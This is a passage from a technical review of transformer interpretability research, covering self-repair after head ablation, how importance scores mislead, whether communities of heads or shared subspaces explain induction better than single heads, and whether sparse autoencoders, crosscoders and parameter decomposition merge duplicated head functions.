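| −1 (reversed) | 4 | 1 |

Measuring only the intact model and the midpoint doesn't distinguish the two components, because both go from −2 to 1. The component with the fixed response seems to compensate, although its rule never changes.

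Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A counterweight can still contribute toward the right answer in the intact model. For example, with own = 4 and $\gamma=-3$, it would contribute 1 in the intact model and 4 at the midpoint, which is how a typical backup head behaves.

The test used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the signal, and reversing them cut the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to various values of $\lambda$ and, at each value, replaced a later component's activation with the one it had on the partner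 statement. They then measured how much this preference fell.

The later components were mostly single neurons, along with some narrow parts of attention heads. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. This proportion may not hold in general, because Ahmad and colleagues considered only components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

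The strongest counterweight neuron in Qwen contributed about −2.9 in the intact model. Its fitted line gives −1.8 at the midpoint and −0.6 at full reversal of the signal, so the neuron would still oppose the right verdict, but less strongly. Someone who measured only the rise in its contribution after a deletion could mistake it for a backup component.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three values of $\lambda$ (1, 0 and −1) and tested it at 0.5 and −0.5, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slight curve predicted these points better, so the response is only approximately linear. It usually levelled off beyond full reversal. The results are evidence against a sharp switch at one common value of $\lambda$, but they are averages over hundreds of statements. A component's average could also change smoothly if it switched at a different point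 on each statement.

They also tried the method on the Mary-and-John circuit by changing the signal from two of the three Name Movers. Of the ten heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, and all seven offset the change. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, about seven times the next largest, as copy suppression would predict. The third Name Mover was also among the seven, so it partly compensates for the other two.

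Wang and colleagues had found four backup heads that closely resembled Name Movers, three of them in layers that Ahmad and colleagues could test. Two of the three showed no measurable response, and the third had a small slope. The heads that looked most like duplicates were therefore not the ones that compensated most in this experiment. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, while Ahmad and colleagues left one free to respond and reversed the signal of the others.

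Normalisation also mattered much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. In a check on one strong counterweight in each of three models, it explained at most 4.5% of the change. However, that check replaced the signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way a deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation can matter for deletions, so both estimates can be right.

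Their claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair goes further than their evidence, which covers one kind of verdict in four models and one task in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda's noisy results come from ordinary text, where nobody has yet tested whether each component responds in proportion to the missing signal. For the cases it covers, the fixed response is still a simpler explanation than a repair mechanism, and it doesn't require a model to have learned anything about damage.

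### What an importance score measures

In Rushing and Nanda's example, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, but its ablation score, the loss after later components respond, is 0.2. Calling either number the head's true importance would be misleading. A large direct effect can overstate a head's contribution if later neurons routinely cancel most of it.

Compensation can also change which head ranks higher. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 0.5 and later components make up for 70% of it, while another has a direct effect of 0.3 and nothing compensates for its loss. Their ablation scores are 0.15 and 0.3, so the head with the smaller direct effect ranks higher. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this when the goal is to find circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and self-repair is incomplete. Researchers are most likely to wrongly include or leave out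 heads near the cutoff.

Negative heads can get misleading ablation scores too. Removing head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small more confident in the correct answer, "Mary", so the head looks harmful on that task. On ordinary text, however, the head lowers the model's loss, partly by preventing overconfident guesses.

Normalisation and counterweights can give a head a small ablation score even if no other head has the same function. To show that a duplicate took over, researchers need to find the later components that changed and check whether they now write what the removed head wrote. Wang and colleagues did this for the backup heads.

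The method of removal matters as well. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting the neuron to a value $v$ corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda=-4$ on the true statement, far beyond a full reversal. On the false statement it gives $\lambda=4$, which makes the signal four times stronger. Setting the neuron to its average, here 4, removes the signal from this pair but would not remove it from a pair with a different midpoint.

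Standard ablations may therefore apply a different dose to each prompt. This could explain some of the noise in self-repair, though the straight line can't predict what happens at doses as extreme as 4 or −4.

### Better measurements and their costs

Removing a head together with the heads that might replace it reveals contributions that single removals hide, as when two heads can each do a job alone. Wang and colleagues used this method to justify including each head in their circuit. For each one, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter, and found that removing it as well always changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

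Even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a small sample. Removing whole communities of heads requires fewer tests, but the heads must be grouped correctly. Removing more heads at once also pushes the model further from any state it was in during training, so some of the damage may have little to do with the function under study.

Researchers can instead prevent compensation by holding later components at their usual values, as in path patching, or by freezing the normalisation. This isolates one route by which a head affects the output. It doesn't show what the model would lose if the head were removed, and tracing a whole circuit requires separate runs for each head and each component that might receive its output. Avoiding zero ablation takes less compute and reduces the distortion from normalisation, since zeros tend to change the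 length of the residual stream most, but backup heads and counterweights can still respond.

Graded interventions can show whether a component was already responding to the removed signal. Using five values of $\lambda$ takes roughly five times as many runs as using one. The method also requires researchers to know where the signal comes from, and to have pairs of prompts that have opposite answers and that the model answers correctly.

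Most ordinary text has no natural opposite, but researchers could move a head's output in steps from its usual value to its value on an unrelated passage. If later components changed in proportion at each step, even on single tokens, that would support a fixed response. A sudden jump would instead suggest a switch.

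## Whether groups of heads or shared subspaces explain more than single heads

Even accurately measuring what a model loses without a head doesn't show what the head does. A stricter test is to insert the head's output into a different prompt and check whether the function attributed to the head carries over. If single heads often fail this test, a group of heads or a shared subspace might be a better unit of explanation, but the evidence for those units also has problems.

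### Four tests of a head's role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence about a head:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages performance on a task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, putting the head's original output back undoes the damage.
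- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the first operation.

Quirke tested chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. For each model and type of question, Quirke looked for five heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on the others.

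Removing Qwen's five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions that ask for the time some hours before or after a given time, and by at most 0.486 on other types of question. The most important of the five was in the first layer. Restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with only 6% when its output was restored over the answer. This suggests that the head passes information about whether to add or subtract to the rest of the model.

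Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both questions asked for the same operation. The scores of answers in the wrong format also rose. The head's output therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt it came from rather than a specific instruction to add.

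Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. In five cases, the transfer lowered the score of the other question's answer or barely changed it. In the other three, the score rose, but it also rose in the controls.

The heads may still carry information about the operation despite these failures. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and the method worked only in some conditions. Inserting a function vector into Qwen raised its success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The heads were tested only in the harder condition, because every prompt already specified an operation. Two of the eight cases used sets of five heads, and these also failed, though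 Quirke leaves open whether other groups would succeed.

The transfer test also suits some roles better than others. If an induction head finds and copies a token, its output contains the copied token, so moving that output should transfer the token but not the ability to copy. Quirke's results are therefore stronger evidence against claims like "this head selects addition" than against claims like "this head copies tokens".

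### Finding groups in the weights

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looks for groups of heads without choosing a task first. (This is Richard Wang, not the Wang who led the work on the Mary-and-John circuit.) The method measures how well the directions that one component writes to match those that a later component reads from. It uses the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which Wang calls the coupling coefficient, $C$, and applies to whole models, including individual MLP neurons. For a given writer and reader, its square is

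$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between those two directions. The coefficient is high only if the later component reads most strongly from the directions the earlier one writes to most strongly.

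The chance level of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. This is because $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines, and the squared cosines between a random direction and $d$ perpendicular axes sum to one, so they average $1/d$. In GPT-2 small, the chance level of $C^2$ is about 0.0013, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

Randomly initialised models are at this level, but trained models are far from it. A head can affect a later head through its keys, queries or values. Averaged over these three channels, 47% of the possible connections in GPT-2 small are at least two standard deviations above chance. That is too many to treat each one as a meaningful link, so Wang compares each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. By this standard, only 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections count as links.

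Wang then sorts the heads into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members have more links with one another than their total numbers of links would predict. In GPT-2 small, this produces five communities of 19 to 38 heads. The five strongest induction heads are all in the same 30-head community, along with two of the three Name Movers. These induction heads stayed together in all ten runs of the algorithm. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, five given heads would be together only about 0.2% of the time. But these five are in neighbouring layers, and induction heads often read from the same earlier heads, so their grouping is less surprising than that figure suggests.

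Heads in a community are not necessarily duplicates. The algorithm groups heads that can pass information to one another, so a community may contain the heads for both steps of induction, along with heads that have unrelated functions. As Wang notes, the weights also show only which heads could communicate, not which do so on a given text.

### Removing five heads or a whole community

To test whether the community matters for induction, Wang used texts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. GPT-2 small can't predict the tokens the first time, but it can copy them the second time, which lowers its loss from 12.61 to 0.21. Wang mean-ablated various sets of heads and measured how much of this improvement disappeared.

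The table shows the share of in-context copying destroyed in six models. "Five heads" are the five that attend most strongly in the induction pattern. Each control is the median over five random sets of heads, each the same size as the community.

| Model | Size of community | Five heads | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
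| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the repeat worse than the first block.)

GPT-2 medium gives the best evidence for groups. Removing its five strongest induction heads reduced copying by only 4.7%, while removing the community reduced it by 93.4%. Removing random sets of heads of the same size had almost no effect. GPT-Neo gives the weakest evidence, because removing random heads also eliminated most of its copying. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat.

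The comparison is biased against single heads, however, because Wang removed five induction heads from every model, whatever its size. GPT-2 large has five times as many heads as GPT-2 small, and may have many more than five that perform induction. The 3.6% figure could be low because too few heads were removed, or because self-repair made up for the loss. A fairer test for GPT-2 medium would compare the community with the 47 strongest induction heads.

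In GPT-2 small, Wang also removed parts of the community separately. The table includes the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Copying destroyed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other heads | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
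| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

Wang concludes that the other members of the community contain redundant mechanisms that a search for individual heads would miss. This seems partly right, because ablating the previous-token head and the 24 others together does far more damage (72.9%) than their separate effects (1.9% and 13.5%) would suggest, so they can probably substitute for one another.

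But removing the 25 heads destroyed most of the copying even though all five induction heads remained, so the 25 can't just be backups for them. Some of the 25 must supply information that the induction heads need, as previous-token heads do in the standard two-step mechanism. The community therefore looks more like a circuit with several steps, some of them duplicated, than a group of interchangeable heads.

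The community in Pythia 2.8B is too large to test properly. It contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so Wang couldn't draw a control of the same size from the same layers without reusing some of its members. The control shared 222 heads with the community, and removing it destroyed 90.5% of copying, nearly as much as removing the community did. Removing 443 heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, so something inside it clearly matters. But the community includes 43% of the model's heads, and identifying it explains little by itself because we still don't know which heads find the earlier token, which copy it and which do neither.

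How much more a group explains than its individual heads also varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. Removing a group of heads that promote the answer expected from prior knowledge changed some of the models' answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of those answers stayed the same whichever single head from the group was removed. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The paper calls this redundancy, but the result would be the same if the heads made small contributions that add up, because an answer changes only when the total crosses a threshold.

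### A subspace that copying depends on

A shared subspace could be a much smaller unit than a community. To find one, Wang combined the query, key, value and output weights of all heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices, and calculated which directions of the residual stream they use most:

$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^{T}}{\text{tr}(XX^{T})}$$

Each $X$ is one of these matrices, arranged so that its columns are residual stream vectors. Dividing by the trace gives every matrix the same total weight. Wang took the ten eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues and chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about token identity. With these two directions as the columns of $V$, replacing $x$ with $x - VV^{T}x$ before every layer and before the unembedding removes both directions from the model.

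Deleting the two directions removed 82 to 96% of copying in six models, compared with at most 3% for two random directions. The table also shows how much the deletion raised the loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Copying destroyed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
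| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

The damage to ordinary prediction is severe. Even a rise of 1.3 in loss means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by almost three quarters. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so the deletion probably left Pythia 2.8B worse than uniform guessing on ordinary text. It's hard to argue that a subspace is specific to induction if a model can barely predict text without it.

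Wang argues that the effect on copying is more specific than this, at least in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, the deletion raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.25 to 11.89 but hardly changed the loss on the first block. But the first block consists of random tokens, which no model can predict, so most kinds of general damage would not affect its loss.

Copying also depends on directions other than these two. In Pythia 2.8B, Wang also deleted the two main directions of the model's positional information, which are largely different from the chosen pair. This destroyed 87.9% of copying, slightly more than deleting the chosen pair did, and caused less damage on ordinary text. In GPT-2 medium and large, deleting the two directions along which the residual stream varies most also destroyed more copying than deleting the chosen pair, but it harmed ordinary prediction more. Wang's pair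 had the most consistent effect across the six models, but these comparisons make it hard to call that pair *the* induction subspace.

Deleting a subspace shows that a model needs it but doesn't show what the model computes there. Wang chose directions rich in positional information, so one plausible explanation is that previous-token heads use them to find the preceding token. Two dimensions are very unlikely to also carry the identity of the copied token, so heads would still have to use other directions to find and copy that token.

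A more informative experiment would replace the two-dimensional part of the stream with its value from a neighbouring position. If previous-token heads use this part to locate tokens, their attention should shift by one position. Deleting it only from these heads' inputs would also show how much of the damage to copying comes through them.

### The case for a short list of heads

Wang's results also support explanations based on single heads. The five induction heads in GPT-2 small are only 3.5% of the model's heads, but removing them reduced copying by 60.8%. Removing random sets of five heads from the same layers reduced it by a median of 0.5% and at most 1.4%. Removing the whole community reduced copying about 1.6 times as much as removing the five induction heads, but raised the loss on ordinary text almost six times as much.

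Xu could eliminate nearly all induction by removing three to six heads, and random controls usually did less damage. Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with Wang's results. Xu's test offers only a single match, and the 1-billion-parameter models rarely passed it even before losing any heads, so a small loss of signal could be enough to eliminate the behaviour. In Wang's test, most of GPT-2 small's predictions could draw on a long matching passage and were almost perfect, so the model could lose several heads and still copy fairly well.

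Small groups can pass these controls more convincingly than large ones. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* grouped heads that tend to attend to the same inputs, then removed each group to see whether it mattered. In OLMo 1B, removing five first-layer heads raised the loss on the induction test by 1.85, about as much as removing all 16 heads in that layer. Removing random sets of five from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so even this result isn't decisive. In Pythia 1B, removing a scattered group of 25 heads raised the loss by 2.69, compared with 1.47 for random sets from the same layers.

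The same paper reports a counterexample to grouping heads by statistics alone. In OLMoE, analysing inputs with similar expert routing produced a 22-head group, and the grouping on those inputs matched known head types much better than chance. Yet removing the group improved the model's predictions. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same input feature, even if they don't contribute to a shared function. Ablation is therefore needed to test whether a cluster of heads forms a circuit.

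### Comparing a short list with a community

GPT-2 small would suit a direct comparison because its community is fairly small. Researchers could use one set of texts to rank all 144 heads by how well they perform either step of induction, then test the effect of removing the top 5, 10, 20 and 30 on a new set. They could also remove equal numbers of heads from the community, choosing those with the strongest links to one another. If removing the top ten ranked heads destroyed nearly all copying with little damage to ordinary prediction, the community would add little to the explanation. If removing even the top 30 destroyed much less copying than the community's 94.7%, the links between heads would provide information missing from the ranking.

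The experiment needs many more than the five random controls that Wang used for each set of heads. With five controls, the $p$-value is 1/6 even if the tested set does more damage than all of them. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) shows why a small sample is risky. In an image-and-text model, the effects of random sets of heads on one measure ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. The paper repeated two of its comparisons with 250 random sets, which lowers the smallest possible $p$-value to about 0.004.

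*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a set of heads, selected using separate data, with 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 random sets that match its number of heads in each layer. To save computation, it estimates the effect of removing each random set from the effects of removing its heads one at a time. That shortcut would not work here because it misses heads that can replace each other, so researchers would have to remove all the heads in each set together.

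Experiments that remove large groups of heads also need controls for general damage to the model. For a group of 130 heads, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses random sets matched on damage rather than number of heads. In the copying experiment, the equivalent control would be random sets whose removal raises the loss on ordinary text as much as removing the community does. If removing these sets also destroyed most of the copying, the community's effect would not be specific to induction.

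The most direct test would be to keep each set of heads in turn and ablate all the others. The head view predicts that a short list of previous-token and induction heads would preserve most of the copying on varied text, including names, computer code and random tokens. The group view predicts that this list would fail but the 30-head community would succeed. If both failed, copying in GPT-2 small would also depend on heads outside the community, and neither set would fully explain it.

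## Whether learned components remove the duplication

Researchers who favour learned components hope that each one will have a single function, so that several heads doing the same job are represented by one component. Whether this happens depends on which part of a head's computation the method describes.

### Attention-head superposition

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed attention-head superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They suggested that a model could store more attention functions than it has heads by spreading each function over several heads.

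They trained one-layer toy models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "keep … in mind", which predicts "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" came earlier. The rules conflicted in the same way as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which one head can't handle together without errors. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

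Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) showed that two heads can handle a large number of these rules without error. In the example, the first head attends from the current token to itself, raising the logit of "mind" when that token is "in" and of "bay" when it is "at". The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the negative of the first head's output, so the two cancel. The logit of "mind" therefore rises only after "keep". Trained models divided the rules between the heads less neatly, but because two heads could solve the task exactly, the team was no longer certain that "superposition" described the result.

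A second toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is a clearer case. It starts with five true functions, each with its own attention pattern $A_f$ and OV circuit $W_f$, and trains a model to imitate them with two heads. Each head $k$ uses a weighted mix of the five patterns and the same mix of the five OV circuits, with weights $M_{kf}$. Writing $A_f W_g$ for "attend with pattern $f$ and write with circuit $g$", the two heads together compute

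$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_f M_{kf}A_f\Big)\Big(\sum_g M_{kg}W_g\Big)=\sum_{f,g}\Big(\sum_k M_{kf}M_{kg}\Big)A_f W_g$$

The terms with $f=g$ are the true functions. The others are interference, in which one function's pattern moves another function's information. Interference would vanish if the five columns of $M$ were perpendicular, but a plane has only two perpendicular directions. The model can tolerate some interference if the functions rarely write in the same place, and superposition mostly did not appear when the OV circuits were dense. The toy model is also more flexible than a real attention layer, because it can mix patterns with negative weights, which a softmax can't produce.

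In real language models, there is much better evidence that one head can hold several functions than that one function is spread over several heads in this way. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. It attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one. This doesn't require superposition, because a head can write each behaviour's output in a different direction. They suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but is clear when a few heads are viewed together.

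### Merging what heads write

The simplest way to learn units is to ignore the heads and look at what the whole attention layer writes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector $a$ from a few directions $d_i$, chosen from a large dictionary:

$$\hat a = b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Here $f_i \ge 0$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours using few features.

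If $a$ is the attention layer's output, the SAE receives only the sum of what the heads write, so two heads in that layer that write the same thing become one feature. This removes the duplication by discarding which head wrote what. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found recognisable induction and succession features with this method, but the heads contributing to a feature varied from prompt to prompt. An output SAE also can't explain why the heads attended where they did, and it doesn't merge heads that share an attention pattern but write different information.

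Jermyn and colleagues therefore also trained multi-token transcoders, which include the attention step. Each feature reads information at an earlier position, moves it using a weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns, and writes it at a later position. The weights in this mix, called head loadings, measure how much the feature relies on each head. In an 18-layer model, induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several features often had nearly identical loadings.

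To test whether features need more than one head, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version that bound each feature to a single head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features looked less coherent. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition. Heads with identical patterns can't explain this result, since binding a feature to either one would lose nothing. But partial duplicates could, even if each head made sense on its own. For example, if one head copies a name from its first mention and another copies it from the second, one feature that uses both heads can cover both cases, while single-head features would need one for each.

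He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and trained new heads to replace the old ones. (This is Zhengfu He, not the He who led the layer-dropping study.) Their method, Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads, each of which writes in only one direction, to reproduce the layer's output together. For Pythia 160M, it replaces a layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at each token. The small heads share 96 sets of query and key weights, so Lorsa has eight times as many possible attention patterns as the original layer. It also has eight times as many parameters.

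One Lorsa unit performs induction for the word "you". Two heads with the same function, induction heads 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to it. About a quarter of Lorsa's units were spread over several heads. The rest presumably came mainly from one head each, which partly supports the head view.

However, Lorsa did not merge the two heads into a single induction unit. The same layer has separate units for induction on "ve" and on last names, and later layers have units for induction on abbreviations, after "and" or "with", and in Italian. Three units in layer 6 have the same label, "Abbreviations in parentheses". A language model wrote these labels from examples, so units with the same label may still do different things. But if the labels are accurate, some of Lorsa's units duplicate each other, as the original heads did.

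### Merging copies across layers

Induction heads in different layers would still get separate features, because these methods treat each layer on its own. A crosscoder learns one set of features for many layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute each feature's activity from all the layers together and use it to rebuild all of them:

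$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^l=W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^l$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_l\lVert a^l-\hat a^l\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l\lVert W^l_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

Here $a^l$ is the activation vector in layer $l$, and $W^l_{\text{dec},i}$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes there. A feature can point in different directions in different layers, so the crosscoder can merge two per-layer features whenever they are active on the same text.

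The penalty itself doesn't reward merging. If two features are always equally active, one with a vector of length 3 in layer 5 and the other with a vector of length 4 in layer 6, their penalty is proportional to $3+4=7$ whether they are separate or merged. Merging helps because it frees a place in the dictionary for another feature, so a crosscoder with places to spare gains less from merging. Lindsey and colleagues also consider a penalty based on $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, which would reward merging directly, but their experiments used the sum.

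A crosscoder for an 18-layer model had a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, so there was a good deal of repeated structure to merge. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it.

These crosscoders merge features of the residual stream, which is little evidence about heads. If a head writes "Mary" into the stream in layer 5 and nothing removes it, "Mary" will still be there in layer 6, even if no second head wrote it. Lindsey and colleagues note that a feature could also span layers because one layer produces it and the next amplifies it.

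Standard crosscoders may also merge less than they seem to. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that each feature writes to many layers, but on average only one or two determine whether it is active. The paper's alternative restricts the weights to a simpler form and hides random layers during training. In four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B, it cut reconstruction error by 25 to 50% and roughly doubled a measure of how consistently the layers drive each feature.

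Jermyn and colleagues studied heads more directly by training one SAE on the value vectors of both layers 4 and 10, the layers with the clearest induction heads in their model. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. That is roughly what one would expect if almost every feature had a counterpart in the other layer. But both layers compute their values from the same residual stream, so a token's identity could appear in both even if the heads there attended to different places. The result therefore shows that the heads have the same information available to move, but not that they have the same function.

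### Tracing why heads attend

An attribution graph describes how a model processed one prompt. Its nodes are the active features and its edges show how strongly each feature influenced later ones. Early versions took the attention patterns as given, so they could show that a model copied a name but not why it attended to that name. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by writing the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ as a sum over pairs of features:

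$$x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\,x_j=\sum_{f,g} a_f\,a_g\;v_f^T W_Q^T W_K\,v_g+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Feature $f$ is active at position $i$ with strength $a_f$ and direction $v_f$, and feature $g$ is active at position $j$ with strength $a_g$ and direction $v_g$. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". A small set of heads carries "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores come partly from a general preference for names and partly from a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Removing that feature from these heads' keys stopped the model from copying "Sally", and it predicted generic aunts' names instead. The same explanation covers several heads, but only for this one prompt. Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to do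 other things on other text.

In the experiment, the researchers had to change about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating. Self-repair therefore still complicates testing an explanation, even when the explanation is in terms of features.

The same method can also separate heads that an output SAE would merge. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy literally, while later ones match more loosely. One matches rhymes, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head's would, so the two heads differ only in their QK circuits. Two such heads could have the same output on some text and still need different explanations.

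### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activations. The most extensive test on a language model's attention layers is Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^T+\Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A layer's query matrix stacks the query weights of all its heads, so a single piece can affect every head.

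A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token, from $g_c=0$ (not at all) to $g_c=1$ (fully). The method then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and checks whether the model's predictions survive. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+\beta_3\sum_c g_c^{\,p}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

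This expression omits the averages over tokens and matrices. The first two terms measure how much the predictions change when the $m_c$ are chosen to do the most damage and when they are random. The third keeps the number of needed pieces low, the fourth encourages pieces that are needed on little of the text, and the last keeps the remainder small.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needs 205 at a typical token. The table shows the loss without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

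| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The clearest example of learned components merging a function duplicated across heads is in layer 1. Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also favour recent tokens. One query piece and one key piece, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, account for much of this. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect. This single pair of pieces can explain behaviour that a head-by-head account would attribute to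 several previous-token heads of varying strength.

The merger covers only where the heads attend. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared what information the heads move. The heads read from subspaces that were about as different as random ones, or slightly more different, and wrote to subspaces that were at most slightly more alike than random ones. This agrees with the finding in larger models that heads in a layer come to share keys much more than values, as one would expect given limited head width.

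The method may cause some of the spreading across heads. The loss penalizes each piece the model needs, however many heads it affects, so one piece that covers six heads adds a smaller penalty than six pieces that cover one each. If several heads read the same direction on the same text, merging their pieces reduces the total number even if the heads use that direction for different purposes. The query piece in the example also has more than one role, since with a different key piece it directs attention to punctuation and line breaks. A fair control would restrict each piece to one head, as Jermyn and colleagues did with features, and measure how many more pieces the model needs for the same accuracy.

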